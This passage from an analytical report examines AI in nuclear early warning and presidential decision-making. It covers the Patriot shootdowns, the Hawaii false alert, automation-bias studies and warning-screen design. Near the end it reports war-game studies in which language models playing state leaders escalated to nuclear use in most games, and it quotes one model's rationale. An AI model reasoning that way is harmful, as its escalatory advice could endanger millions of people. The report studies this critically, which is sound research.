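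Testers can also replay old crises, giving the program only the data available on each date, and count how often it would have predicted an attack. Able Archer would be a good case to include. Running the program on their own country's forces during an exercise would also be useful, since the testers know for certain that no attack is planned. The Board noted that it had not systematically matched American military activity with Soviet reactions, and thought such a review would be very helpful.

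These tests can give a reasonable estimate of how often a system would raise false alarms. Their estimates of missed attacks are much less reliable, because an enemy would try to hide its real preparations. Testers can ask a separate team to conceal simulated preparations, but the result will depend on how well that team imagines what the enemy would do.

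## Displays and operators' trust, from the Patriot shootdowns to the Hawaii alert

Warning software affects a decision only through what people see on a screen and how much they believe it. Operators can err through automation bias, accepting a machine's output without enough checking, or through algorithm aversion, rejecting it despite good evidence that it is reliable. The military publishes little about how its nuclear warning crews behave, so most of the evidence comes from elsewhere. The most useful cases are two mistaken launches by the Patriot air-defence system in 2003 and a false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018. Neither case involved machine learning, but operators of a system that used it would face much the same problem.

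### Two shootdowns in 2003

Patriot is an American system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. It also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, probably all successfully, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in that time, so Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 flights, but those two mistakes made up almost a fifth of its 11 engagements.

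The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the target an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

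The inquiry found a separate reason for each part of this false picture. Patriot's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path, and its programmers had set limits wide enough to cover many such missiles from around the world. The Tornado's flight path fell within those limits as it began its descent. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler IFF code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. If the crew had waited before firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

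The missing reply was weaker evidence than it must have seemed. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. If, say, 1 in 100 friendly aircraft failed to answer, there would be

4,000 × 0.01 = 40

silent friendly aircraft for every enemy missile. The flight path made a missile more likely, but a crew that saw only the symbol could not tell how much of the computer's verdict rested on silence.

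After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s explains that they left Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby so that it could not fire. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile, and the officer in charge at the battalion command post ordered the launchers to "ready". According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But Patriot was still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The reported missile was a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The interceptor searched for a target with its own seeker, found a Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

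Central Command gave a different account in its summary. As The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes it, operators mistook the jet itself for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. Hawley studied the incident for the Army and gives far more detail about the controls, so his explanation of the launch seems more likely to be right. The Defense Science Board's full report, which might settle the matter, is classified.

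According to the summary, two batteries reported the missile, and their agreement made everyone more confident that it was real. The operators treated this agreement as independent confirmation. It was probably a common-cause failure, because both batteries used the same type of radar and the same software, which made their errors likely to coincide.

### Supervising a system that is usually right

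Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard had to act with little human help, and few friendly aircraft would have been at that height for it to mistake for targets. But Patriot worked in crowded airspace. Hawley complains that its automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators could influence an engagement. He warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper.

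The Army had also trained crews to trust the software. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot officers had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. Hawley has an interest in showing his warning was correct, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training.

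Hawley concludes more broadly that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic. The Pentagon already required "positive human control" over such weapons, but he says this could mean little more than having someone sit at the console. The same objection applies to STRATCOM's promise to keep a human in the loop, unless STRATCOM also specifies what that person must be able to see, understand and stop.

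An Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but he reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

A learned classifier might have distinguished a descending Tornado from a missile better than Patriot's fixed limits did, but there were simpler remedies. Programmers could have narrowed the limits to weapons Iraq was known to have, the battery could have loaded the missing IFF codes, and planners could have set aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. A line on the screen warning that a ready launcher would fire immediately might have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown.

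### The Hawaii alert, January 2018

On the morning of 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received an alert that read "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." The state's emergency agency had sent it during a drill. Two official accounts appeared within three weeks. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018) is the state's report, and *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presents the early findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephones.

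The drill took place during a shift change. The incoming supervisor thought it was only for the outgoing staff and was not in position to supervise. The outgoing supervisor telephoned the watch room, pretending to be the military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. The recording began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "this is not a drill", which belonged in the script for a real attack.

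The officer at the alert computer then had to send a real test message. Under the checklist, staff were to simulate every other action in the drill, including the siren and the calls to the counties. The menu listed test alerts and live alerts together, and the officer chose a live one. The computer displayed the same prompt it used for tests, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked "yes", and the software did not require anyone else to approve.

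It is still unclear whether this was a slip or a deliberate response to a missile the officer thought was real. The officer said in a written statement that they had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and had believed the threat was real. Everyone else in the room understood it was an exercise. Oliveira notes that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley did not judge whether the statement was true.

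The two explanations call for different safeguards. Oliveira recommended a prompt asking whether the user really wanted to send a "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert". That would catch a slip, but an officer who believed a missile was coming would have answered yes. Requiring a second officer's approval would probably have stopped the alert in either case, and the agency introduced this rule afterwards. Wiley called such a check the most important missing safeguard.

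Staff had practised the checklist successfully 26 times. By the same reasoning as for Northrop's missile filter, 26 successes show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 11%. The agency had also changed its alert software in mid-December, and many staff thought their training on it was inadequate.

### Thirty-eight minutes to correct it

The agency knew within a minute or two that it had sent a false alert. Pacific Command also knew that there was no missile, but the public did not find out until much later.

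| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the live alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, the first sign in the room that the alert has gone out |
| 8:12 | Staff cancel further transmission of the alert |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 8:27 | Staff discuss how to send a second alert |
| 8:30 | Staff reach the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which agrees in 45 seconds |
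| 8:31 | An official logs in and starts to prepare the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, television and radio |

The cancellation at 8:12 stopped the message from appearing on phones that had not yet received it, but it did not remove the message from other phones or tell anyone that the danger was over. The agency had no prepared "all clear" message and no step in its checklist for an alert sent by mistake. Its planners had already noticed that it needed an "all clear" message, and Oliveira thought that having one would have prevented the delay. A later state review, the Hawaii Department of Defense's *Preparedness Report* (2018), accepted all his findings.

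Staff also believed, wrongly, that they had to consult FEMA before sending the correction. By the official times, this mistake delayed it by only a few minutes. Staff took 20 minutes to meet to discuss a second alert, and after logging in they took another 14 minutes to send it. Neither Oliveira nor Wiley explains why the last step took so long. A missile from North Korea would take about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, so a real one would have landed before the correction arrived.

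AI could have done little here. The agency needed separate screens for tests and live alerts, a second person's approval and a correction written in advance. A direct link from Pacific Command could also have shown its current assessment beside the send button. Such a link would be safer if it informed the officer but could not block the alert, because otherwise a broken connection could stop a real warning.

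A cancel button was not enough. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later found that FEMA recommended, but did not require, that alert software let users preview or cancel a message. Maui Now reported that the inspector general did not think the lack of a requirement had caused the Hawaii alert.

### Experiments on who trusts the machine

Inquiries rarely follow when people use a machine's advice successfully, so these cases cannot show how common automation bias is. Experiments can help measure it, within limits. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents identified aircraft in an imagined military setting, then received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answers. The researchers also varied how thoroughly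 the adviser had supposedly been trained and tested.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. People who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. They compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People's choices also depended on how difficult the task was, how much they trusted AI in general and how the adviser's competence was described.

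This suggests that a short introductory course could make operators more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. The survey does not prove this, because it compared different people rather than the same people before and after training. Its questions were also about aircraft, in a situation with no real danger. An officer facing a possible nuclear attack might be much more sceptical, or too frightened to look for another explanation.

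Military training could increase or reduce automation bias, because officers learn to act quickly and rely on their equipment but also learn its limits. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at matching their trust to the adviser's reliability.

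This is encouraging, but the cadets were students, not working officers. The 45% of invited cadets who volunteered took the survey without the noise, fatigue or deadline of a command post. The researchers acknowledge they cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference. The academy may attract people who are more careful with this kind of task, and the comparison group came from nine countries, while the cadets all attended one American academy.

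Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Operators would therefore be more likely to miss an error by a missile-warning program that had worked well for ten years than by one with a mixed record.

A 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gives a sense of how large the effect can be. Students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about two-thirds of cases, even though other instruments showed that it was wrong. Professional operators would presumably do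 better than students, although the Patriot crews were also professionals.

Designers cannot learn anything about automation bias from the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, without evidence of what the people approving the target saw. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that American forces made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which applies AI to identifying targets, in the war against Iran. This establishes that AI had a part in the wider campaign, but not that the software proposed the school as a target or that someone accepted its advice too readily.

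### Do explanations and confidence scores help?

A common proposal is to have the AI explain its answers. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021 with people judging product reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. A fluent explanation seems to work partly as persuasion, at least when checking it takes as much work as solving the problem alone.

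Confidence scores have a slightly better record. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. Showing people the AI's confidence helped them trust it more when it was likely to be right and less when it was not. But their final decisions did not become more accurate, apparently because they had too little information that the AI lacked. An officer who has only the satellite track that the program uses would be in a similar position.

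Making people think before they see the answer has worked better. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos ran an experiment with 199 people in 2021, in which an AI helped to plan healthier meals. Some participants had to make their own choice first, some had to wait for the AI's answer, and some had to request it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so asking operators which screen they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

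None of these experiments involved a rare and catastrophic event, so they are better evidence of what can fail than of how well any remedy would work at NORAD.

### Ignoring a correct warning

A display that makes operators more sceptical can also make them reject a true warning. On the morning of the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, radar operators reported a large group of approaching aircraft. The officer who took the call told them not to worry, because he was expecting American bombers. Knowledge of the wider situation, which later helped Petrov dismiss a false alarm, gave this officer a harmless explanation for a real attack.

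Kahn and colleagues use the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected the identification. The Navy's investigation, however, found that the system had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported a descending one with a military code. The displays gave altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare readings over time to tell whether the aircraft was rising. The crew seem to have misread the system as much as they disbelieved it.

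The problem is worse when the target is rare, and missile-warning crews watch for a nuclear attack, which has never happened. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Organisations can also overcorrect. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to get permission. By luck, no more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction did no harm.

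### Rules for a warning screen

None of the following rules requires AI. Outsiders cannot tell how many of them the military already uses, because it does not publish the layout of its nuclear warning displays.

The screen should show the original evidence beside the system's classification. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado needed to know which features had produced the missile symbol, and the Vincennes crew needed to see that the airliner was climbing. But the students in Skitka's experiment could see the correct readings and still followed bad advice, so displaying the evidence will not be enough on its own.

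Officers should therefore record a judgement before the machine's verdict appears. It could be as brief as "launch", "not a launch" or "cannot tell". The evidence for this comes from the meal-planning experiment, a very different task from missile warning, and the step would take a few seconds when officers have very little time. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents and the West Point cadets also answered before they received advice, so their results may understate how much people rely on a machine when they see its answer first.

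The display must also distinguish a sensor that has looked and found nothing from one that is broken or cannot yet see the target. Suppose that an officer puts the chance of a real launch at 50%, and that a second satellite, watching the same area, would detect 95% of real launches and almost never report a false one. If it is working and reports nothing, the chance of a real launch falls to

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 5%.

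If that satellite is switched off, the chance remains 50%. In an attack, it might send no data because the enemy had disabled it. The screen would show the same blank space in all three situations.

Displays should show uncertainty as a record of past results rather than as a bare percentage. A count such as "12 of the last 50 tracks like this were real" reflects how common false tracks are, which a classifier's score may not. A 2017 review of many experiments by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that people solved about 4% of such probability problems when they received percentages and about 24% when they received counts. Most people got the problems wrong even with counts, so the screen should do the calculation for them. Horowitz and Kahn found that the way a program's competence is described affects how much people rely on it, so nobody should label a program "highly tested" without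 saying what the tests covered.

Buttons should be labeled with their consequences. "Ready" and "Are you sure?" both left out the most important fact, that the next action would be real.

Correcting a warning should take no more steps than sending one. The system should automatically send the correction to everyone who received the warning and prompt each of them to acknowledge it. The correction still needs the same approval by two people, because otherwise one confused officer or intruder could withdraw a genuine warning and cause an attack to be missed.

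### One screen, before and after

The table uses an entirely invented example to compare a poor screen with one that follows the rules. A satellite has reported five missiles leaving a distant launch site. Three minutes have passed, and the ground radars cannot yet detect missiles at that height and distance. A second satellite is working and has detected nothing.

| Part of the screen | Before | After |
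|---|---|---|
| Headline | "Missile attack: 5 inbound" | "Satellite A reports 5 heat sources, 3 minutes ago" |
| Evidence | Five red symbols on a map | Satellite A's images and brightness readings, beside those of a known launch |
| Other sensors | Nothing | "Satellite B: working, same area in view, no detection. Radars: working, cannot see these objects before minute 12" |
| Officer's judgement | None requested | "Launch", "not a launch" or "cannot tell", recorded before the verdict |
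| Program's verdict | "98% confidence" | "Probable launch. In 50 similar cases, 12 were real launches. None was an attack" |
| Sending a warning | "Confirm" | "Send LIVE attack warning to the Pentagon and STRATCOM", with a second officer's approval |
| Correcting it | No button | "Withdraw warning", with the same recipients and approvals |

The first screen gives the officer one conclusion and one obvious action. The second shows the disagreement between the satellites before the program's assessment. The officer still cannot be sure that the report is false, and the screen should not present it as certainly false. But the officer can report a possible launch with low confidence, ask about Satellite B and say when radar evidence will be available.

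The second screen takes longer to read, which could be a serious problem if a submarine had fired from nearby. Designers could put the state of the other sensors at the top and leave the images for anyone with time to examine them. The sensor panels would also need a data route separate from the program's.

Only trials with working crews could show whether the new screen was better, and those trials should count wrong verdicts accepted separately from right verdicts rejected. Suppose a program reports an attack 100 times and is right 90 times. With the old screen, officers accept seven of the wrong verdicts and reject one of the right ones, while with the new screen they accept three wrong ones and reject five right ones. Officers make eight mistakes with either screen, but the new one leads to four fewer false alarms and four more missed attacks. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends,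 as with dual phenomenology, on how well the country could survive a missed warning.

AI could help prepare these trials. Hawley wanted crews to practise on difficult cases instead of routine drills, and a program could generate many plausible mixtures of real launches, sunlight, broken sensors and missing reports. Crews would learn when the machine fails without waiting years for a real failure. This training would have to run on computers not connected to the live system, because the 1979 false alarm showed how convincing exercise data can be when it reaches a live system.

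## Advice to the leader who must decide

An officer who reads a warning screen correctly can only report it, and the president must then decide what to do. No president has had to do this during a missile attack, so researchers have watched other people do it in a simulation.

### Fifteen minutes as president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, of a peace research institute in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality experience called The Nuclear Biscuit, after the nickname for the president's code card. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021. Alexander Glaser of Princeton was the principal investigator. CISAC's *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (2024), the notice of a talk Weiner gave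 at Stanford, describes one experiment and two controlled observations, but not what the experiment varied.

In a virtual-reality simulation, the participant plays the president. An alarm sounds, and an officer takes the participant to a secure room where a clock counts down from 15 minutes. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a voice from Strategic Command pressing the president to decide before time runs out. Participants can talk to advisers. They then see three retaliatory options, which would kill between 5 and 45 million people according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, a summary from Kütt's institute, IFSH. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the launch codes, and participants never learn what happened next.

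Most participants launched. ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'* reprints a Guardian report in which Kütt said that "only very few decided not to respond". Riles's interview with Weiner, *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, says two-thirds launched, even though they had heard that the warning might be false. The Financial Times reported 90%. These figures may describe different groups, and the project's own page gives neither a percentage nor a sample size. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, have deposited transcripts of the sessions and the interviews that followed, so other researchers can check the count.

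All three options were strikes, so a participant who wanted to wait had to come up with that option and insist on it under time pressure. That may explain part of the result, but the size of that effect is unclear from the headline figures, because some people would have retaliated whatever was on the list. Participants also knew that nobody would die, and some may have felt they were expected to pick something.

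### The list of options

Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment in which Weiner tested the effect of the list more directly. Some people chose only among strikes with different death tolls, while others also had an explicit option not to launch. More people declined to launch when they could see that option. Weiner said the additional people who declined would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. The article does not give the size of the difference.

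Adding a worse strike to the list of options may also make a smaller one seem more acceptable. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), 2,957 American adults considered an imagined ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. Each first chose between continuing the war and a single nuclear strike, which would kill 100,000 civilians in half of the surveys and 2 million in the other half. Later they chose again with both strikes on the list. Some who had first rejected a nuclear strike now chose the smaller one as a lesser evil.

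Part of that shift needs no psychological explanation, because someone could consistently reject a strike that would kill 2 million people and accept one that would kill 100,000. The clearer evidence comes from people who first rejected the smaller strike and accepted it only after it was presented alongside a worse one. Marketing researchers call this the decoy effect. However, the second question described a revised military plan, which some people may have taken as a hint to reconsider. None of the respondents was under attack, so these surveys are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a real conference.

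An easy remedy is to print "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page and in the same format as the strike options, as Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente recommend in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*. They also recommend checklists, independent challenges and deliberate delays. Daniel Post, a co-author of the Iran study who used to advise STRATCOM on nuclear strikes, goes further in NTI's *Risky Business*. He suggests requiring the president to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council before any nuclear strike decision that has no urgent deadline.

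General Cotton of STRATCOM wanted software to help him offer a president options in minutes instead of hours. A program that drafts options also determines which ones appear together, so it could unintentionally include a decoy, an option that makes a similar one look better by comparison. Designers could require "do not launch" on every list and test several versions of each list on people beforehand. They would need to do the same for lists that human planners write.

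### What a program could do during the conference

Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI belongs throughout nuclear command, control and communications, but that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. An AI program that advises the president is hard to classify under that rule, because it would not make the decision but could influence it more than any sensor does.

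The most obvious use of AI here is to summarise the evidence. In the warning-screen example, where only one of two satellites reported missiles, a program might write "five missiles detected, radar confirmation pending". This would be accurate but would omit the most important fact, that the second satellite had not reported any missiles. A fixed form with a box for each sensor would always show this. Language models are more useful for material that fits no form, such as hundreds of intelligence reports from the previous week, and analysts would usually have time to check those summaries before a crisis reached the president.

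A program could also answer a president's questions, such as whether the bombers can be called back or how many missiles would survive if he waited ten minutes. A language model can give a fluent wrong answer to either, and nobody on the call would have time to find the mistake. But most of these questions are predictable, so staff could write and check the answers in peacetime, and the program would only have to find the right one and display it unchanged. It would take the current state of the forces straight from a database.

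Testing assumptions is harder to prepare in advance. A plan for immediate retaliation is based on the assumptions that the warning is true, that the suspected country fired the missiles, and that waiting would do more harm than good. Software could change one assumption at a time and recalculate the result. Riles reports Weiner's observation that people under pressure reverted to protecting military assets instead of putting human survival first, so how much it would matter to lose some silo missiles would be a good assumption to test. Rules-based software is enough for these calculations, which are ordinary simulation. A language model might help a president request them in plain words.

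Higgins (2025) argues in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* that leaders should always be able to check an AI's conclusion against independent sources. He also suggests running several algorithms trained on different data. That would help only if the algorithms also received different evidence.

### A program that argues the attack is not real

The most ambitious proposal would use a program to dispute the warning system's conclusions. Sankaran's *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (War on the Rocks, 2019) starts from a complaint by Richard Garwin, a physicist who worked on the first hydrogen bomb. Garwin wrote that the warning system leaves the decision-maker "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors and the communication systems". By the time a president hears of an attack, computers and officers have already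 classified it, and he has little basis for doubting them.

Sankaran thinks more AI would bring only small gains in processing sensor data, which is already fast. He proposes an algorithm that would look for evidence that no attack is happening and present it to leaders who expect the worst. It would use other information besides sensor data, and its developers would train it on past false alarms.

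His two models for such an adviser are Petrov and Perroots. The comparison with Perroots is loose because, unlike Petrov, he was not judging a report of incoming missiles.

Training data would be a serious problem, because the best-documented false alarms number fewer than a dozen and had very different causes. A model cannot learn much from so few examples about what will cause the next one. But people can use the same history to write a checklist in an afternoon, starting with the questions that American officers asked in 1979 and 1980.

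AI might be better suited to searching for harmless explanations of a warning. Norway announced its 1995 rocket launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar operators. A program that compared each detection with launch notices, satellite re-entries, solar angles, maintenance logs and exercise schedules could find a harmless explanation in seconds, whatever language or format the notice was in. It could then show an officer the document to check.

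The first objection to a standing dissenter is that people learn to ignore it. During the Vietnam War, President Johnson's colleagues came to treat George Ball, an under secretary of state who opposed escalation, as the official devil's advocate. James Thomson, who worked in the White House at the time, wrote that this made Ball's dissent comfortable for everyone and changed nothing. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person playing devil's advocate stimulated original thinking less than a person who really disagreed.

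Probability gives another reason to expect this. Suppose that a president thinks there is a 50% chance that an attack is real. If a program argues against every warning, its argument says nothing about this one, and the chance should stay at 50%. Now suppose that the program speaks only when it finds a good harmless explanation, and that it finds one in 90% of false alarms and, wrongly, in 30% of real attacks. When it speaks, the chance of a real attack falls to

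(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 25%.

When it finds nothing, the chance rises to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 88%.

So if a program's objections can be useful, the lack of an objection will also push the president towards launching. In 1983 such a program would probably have found no explanation, and that would have looked like confirmation of the warning. Developers could estimate the 90% from past and simulated false alarms, but they have no real attacks from which to estimate the 30%.

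The second objection also concerns that unknown number. During a real attack, the program may wrongly persuade the leader that the warning has a harmless explanation. An enemy who knew how the program worked could arrange such an explanation, for instance by announcing a space launch for the same hour or starting with only a few missiles. The damage would be limited for a country with submarines at sea, but much greater for one that kept most of its weapons where an enemy could hit them.

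The third objection is that the dissenter might weaken deterrence. If an enemy believed that a machine would lead the president not to launch, a surprise attack on the silos might look safer. This seems overstated for the United States, since its submarines could retaliate even if no one had believed the warning. A program that showed the president why a report was doubtful, and showed in the same place that the submarines could retaliate later, would do little to weaken that threat.

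### Nuclear crises played by language models

Many people would now build such an adviser from a large language model, so it matters how these models behave in a crisis. In an early test in January 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models run the governments of imaginary countries. All five escalated. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* repeats the most quoted explanation a model gave for a nuclear attack: "We have it! Let's use it." That model was a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Rivera's team suggested that the models might have picked up a bias from writing on international relations, which covers how states escalate more than how they stop.

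Another 2024 study, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts took much the same general approach but chose significantly different actions. Both studies used models that companies have long since replaced.

The main 2026 result comes from Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play the leaders of rival states: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 446*, quotes the design. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself. That makes

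(3 × 6) + 3 = 21 games,

with more than 300 turns in all. In 20 of the 21 games, or 95%, at least one player used a tactical nuclear weapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. Models launched strategic strikes, the larger kind that could destroy a country, three times.

Sources differ on what the 95% figure measures. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), describes it as the share of games with nuclear threats, which are much less serious than nuclear use. The count of 20 games with actual use is more specific and works out to the same percentage, so the announcement may have worded the result more mildly.

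In 20 of the 21 games, or 95%, at least one side used a nuclear weapon. The rate at which a single model used them could be lower. The 21 games had 42 player positions, so the rate per player was between 48% (20 of 42), if only one side used a nuclear weapon in each of those 20 games, and 95% (40 of 42), if both sides did.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the study as showing that language models use nuclear weapons earlier and more often than people do in the same scenarios. But all 21 games were between models, so the games themselves include no comparison with people. He also notes large differences between the models in both skill and behaviour. This may be the more useful finding for a military buyer, because switching to another company's model, or to next year's version of the same one, could change the advice without anyone intending it to.

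The games show that these models will use nuclear weapons in a fictional contest, at least under Payne's instructions. Nobody should assume that a general-purpose model comes with a strong aversion to nuclear use. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026), suggests that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. The models may also have understood that they were playing a game, and a human player may bomb an imaginary city without being willing to bomb a real one. The games don't show which explanation is right.

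These studies show much less about an AI that advises a human. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that AI does not and will not hold the position such studies give it, because nuclear use comes down to decisions about politics and war. This is a fair reply to anyone who reads Payne's result as a forecast, but a weaker one to the worry about advice, since a president who keeps the decision can still hear a recommendation. Playing a leader in a contest of threats is, however, a different task from judging whether a warning is true. A model that escalates when playing a leader might be careful when judging a warning, or might urge caution so often that leaders stopped listening.

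Researchers would have to test an AI adviser on people to learn how its advice affects decisions, and the Nuclear Biscuit simulation would be a good place to do it. They could randomly assign participants to the ordinary list of options, the same list with "do not launch" added, or the ordinary list with an AI adviser, and make the warning real in half of the sessions. They would separately count launches on false warnings and failures to respond to real ones. They would need about 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in launches from two-thirds to one-half. The second group is essential because adding "do not launch" to the list might help as much as adding an AI adviser.

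### Where two saved minutes go

The usual argument for using AI at this stage is that faster processing gives leaders more time to think. Higgins makes this argument but warns that governments may respond to faster systems by allowing less time for the decision. The preprint *Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) presents a formula in which stress and bias increase a leader's errors and more decision time reduces them. This relationship is a plausible assumption, and the formula does not measure how many errors an extra minute would prevent.

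Suppose software cuts a total of two minutes from the assessment and the preparation of the briefing, so the president joins the conference two minutes earlier. The table compares keeping the decision deadline where it is with moving it two minutes earlier. Its round figures come from the middle of the estimates for an attack with land-based missiles and for an attack from a nearby submarine.

| Minutes after launch | Before the software | Saved time goes to checking | Saved time goes to an earlier deadline |
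|---|---|---|---|
| **Land-based attack** | | | |
| President joins | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Radar confirms | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deadline | 25 | 25 | 23 |
| Time to decide | 17 | 19 | 17 |
| Time left after radar | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| **Submarine attack** | | | |
| President joins | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Radar confirms | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Deadline | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Time to decide | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Time left after radar | 2 | 2 | 0 |

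With an earlier deadline, the president has the same amount of time to decide as before but worse evidence. In the submarine attack, the deadline falls at the same moment as the radar report. The software works perfectly in both columns, and the difference between them comes entirely from the procedure.

Planners might move the deadline earlier for reasonable purposes, such as leaving time to repeat a message or allowing for the enemy's missiles arriving sooner than predicted. Nobody would have to announce that the president was getting less time. A commander on the call might start asking for a decision as soon as the briefing ended.

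Even in the better column, the two extra minutes help less than they seem to, because they come before the radar report, which software cannot speed up. They are useful if someone spends them asking about the second satellite or telephoning a radar site, but do little good if the briefing just runs longer. Saving time after the decision would help more. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) puts the minimum launch sequence at five minutes. If engineers could safely shorten it by one minute, the land-based deadline could move from minute 25 to minute 26, giving the president another minute with all the evidence.

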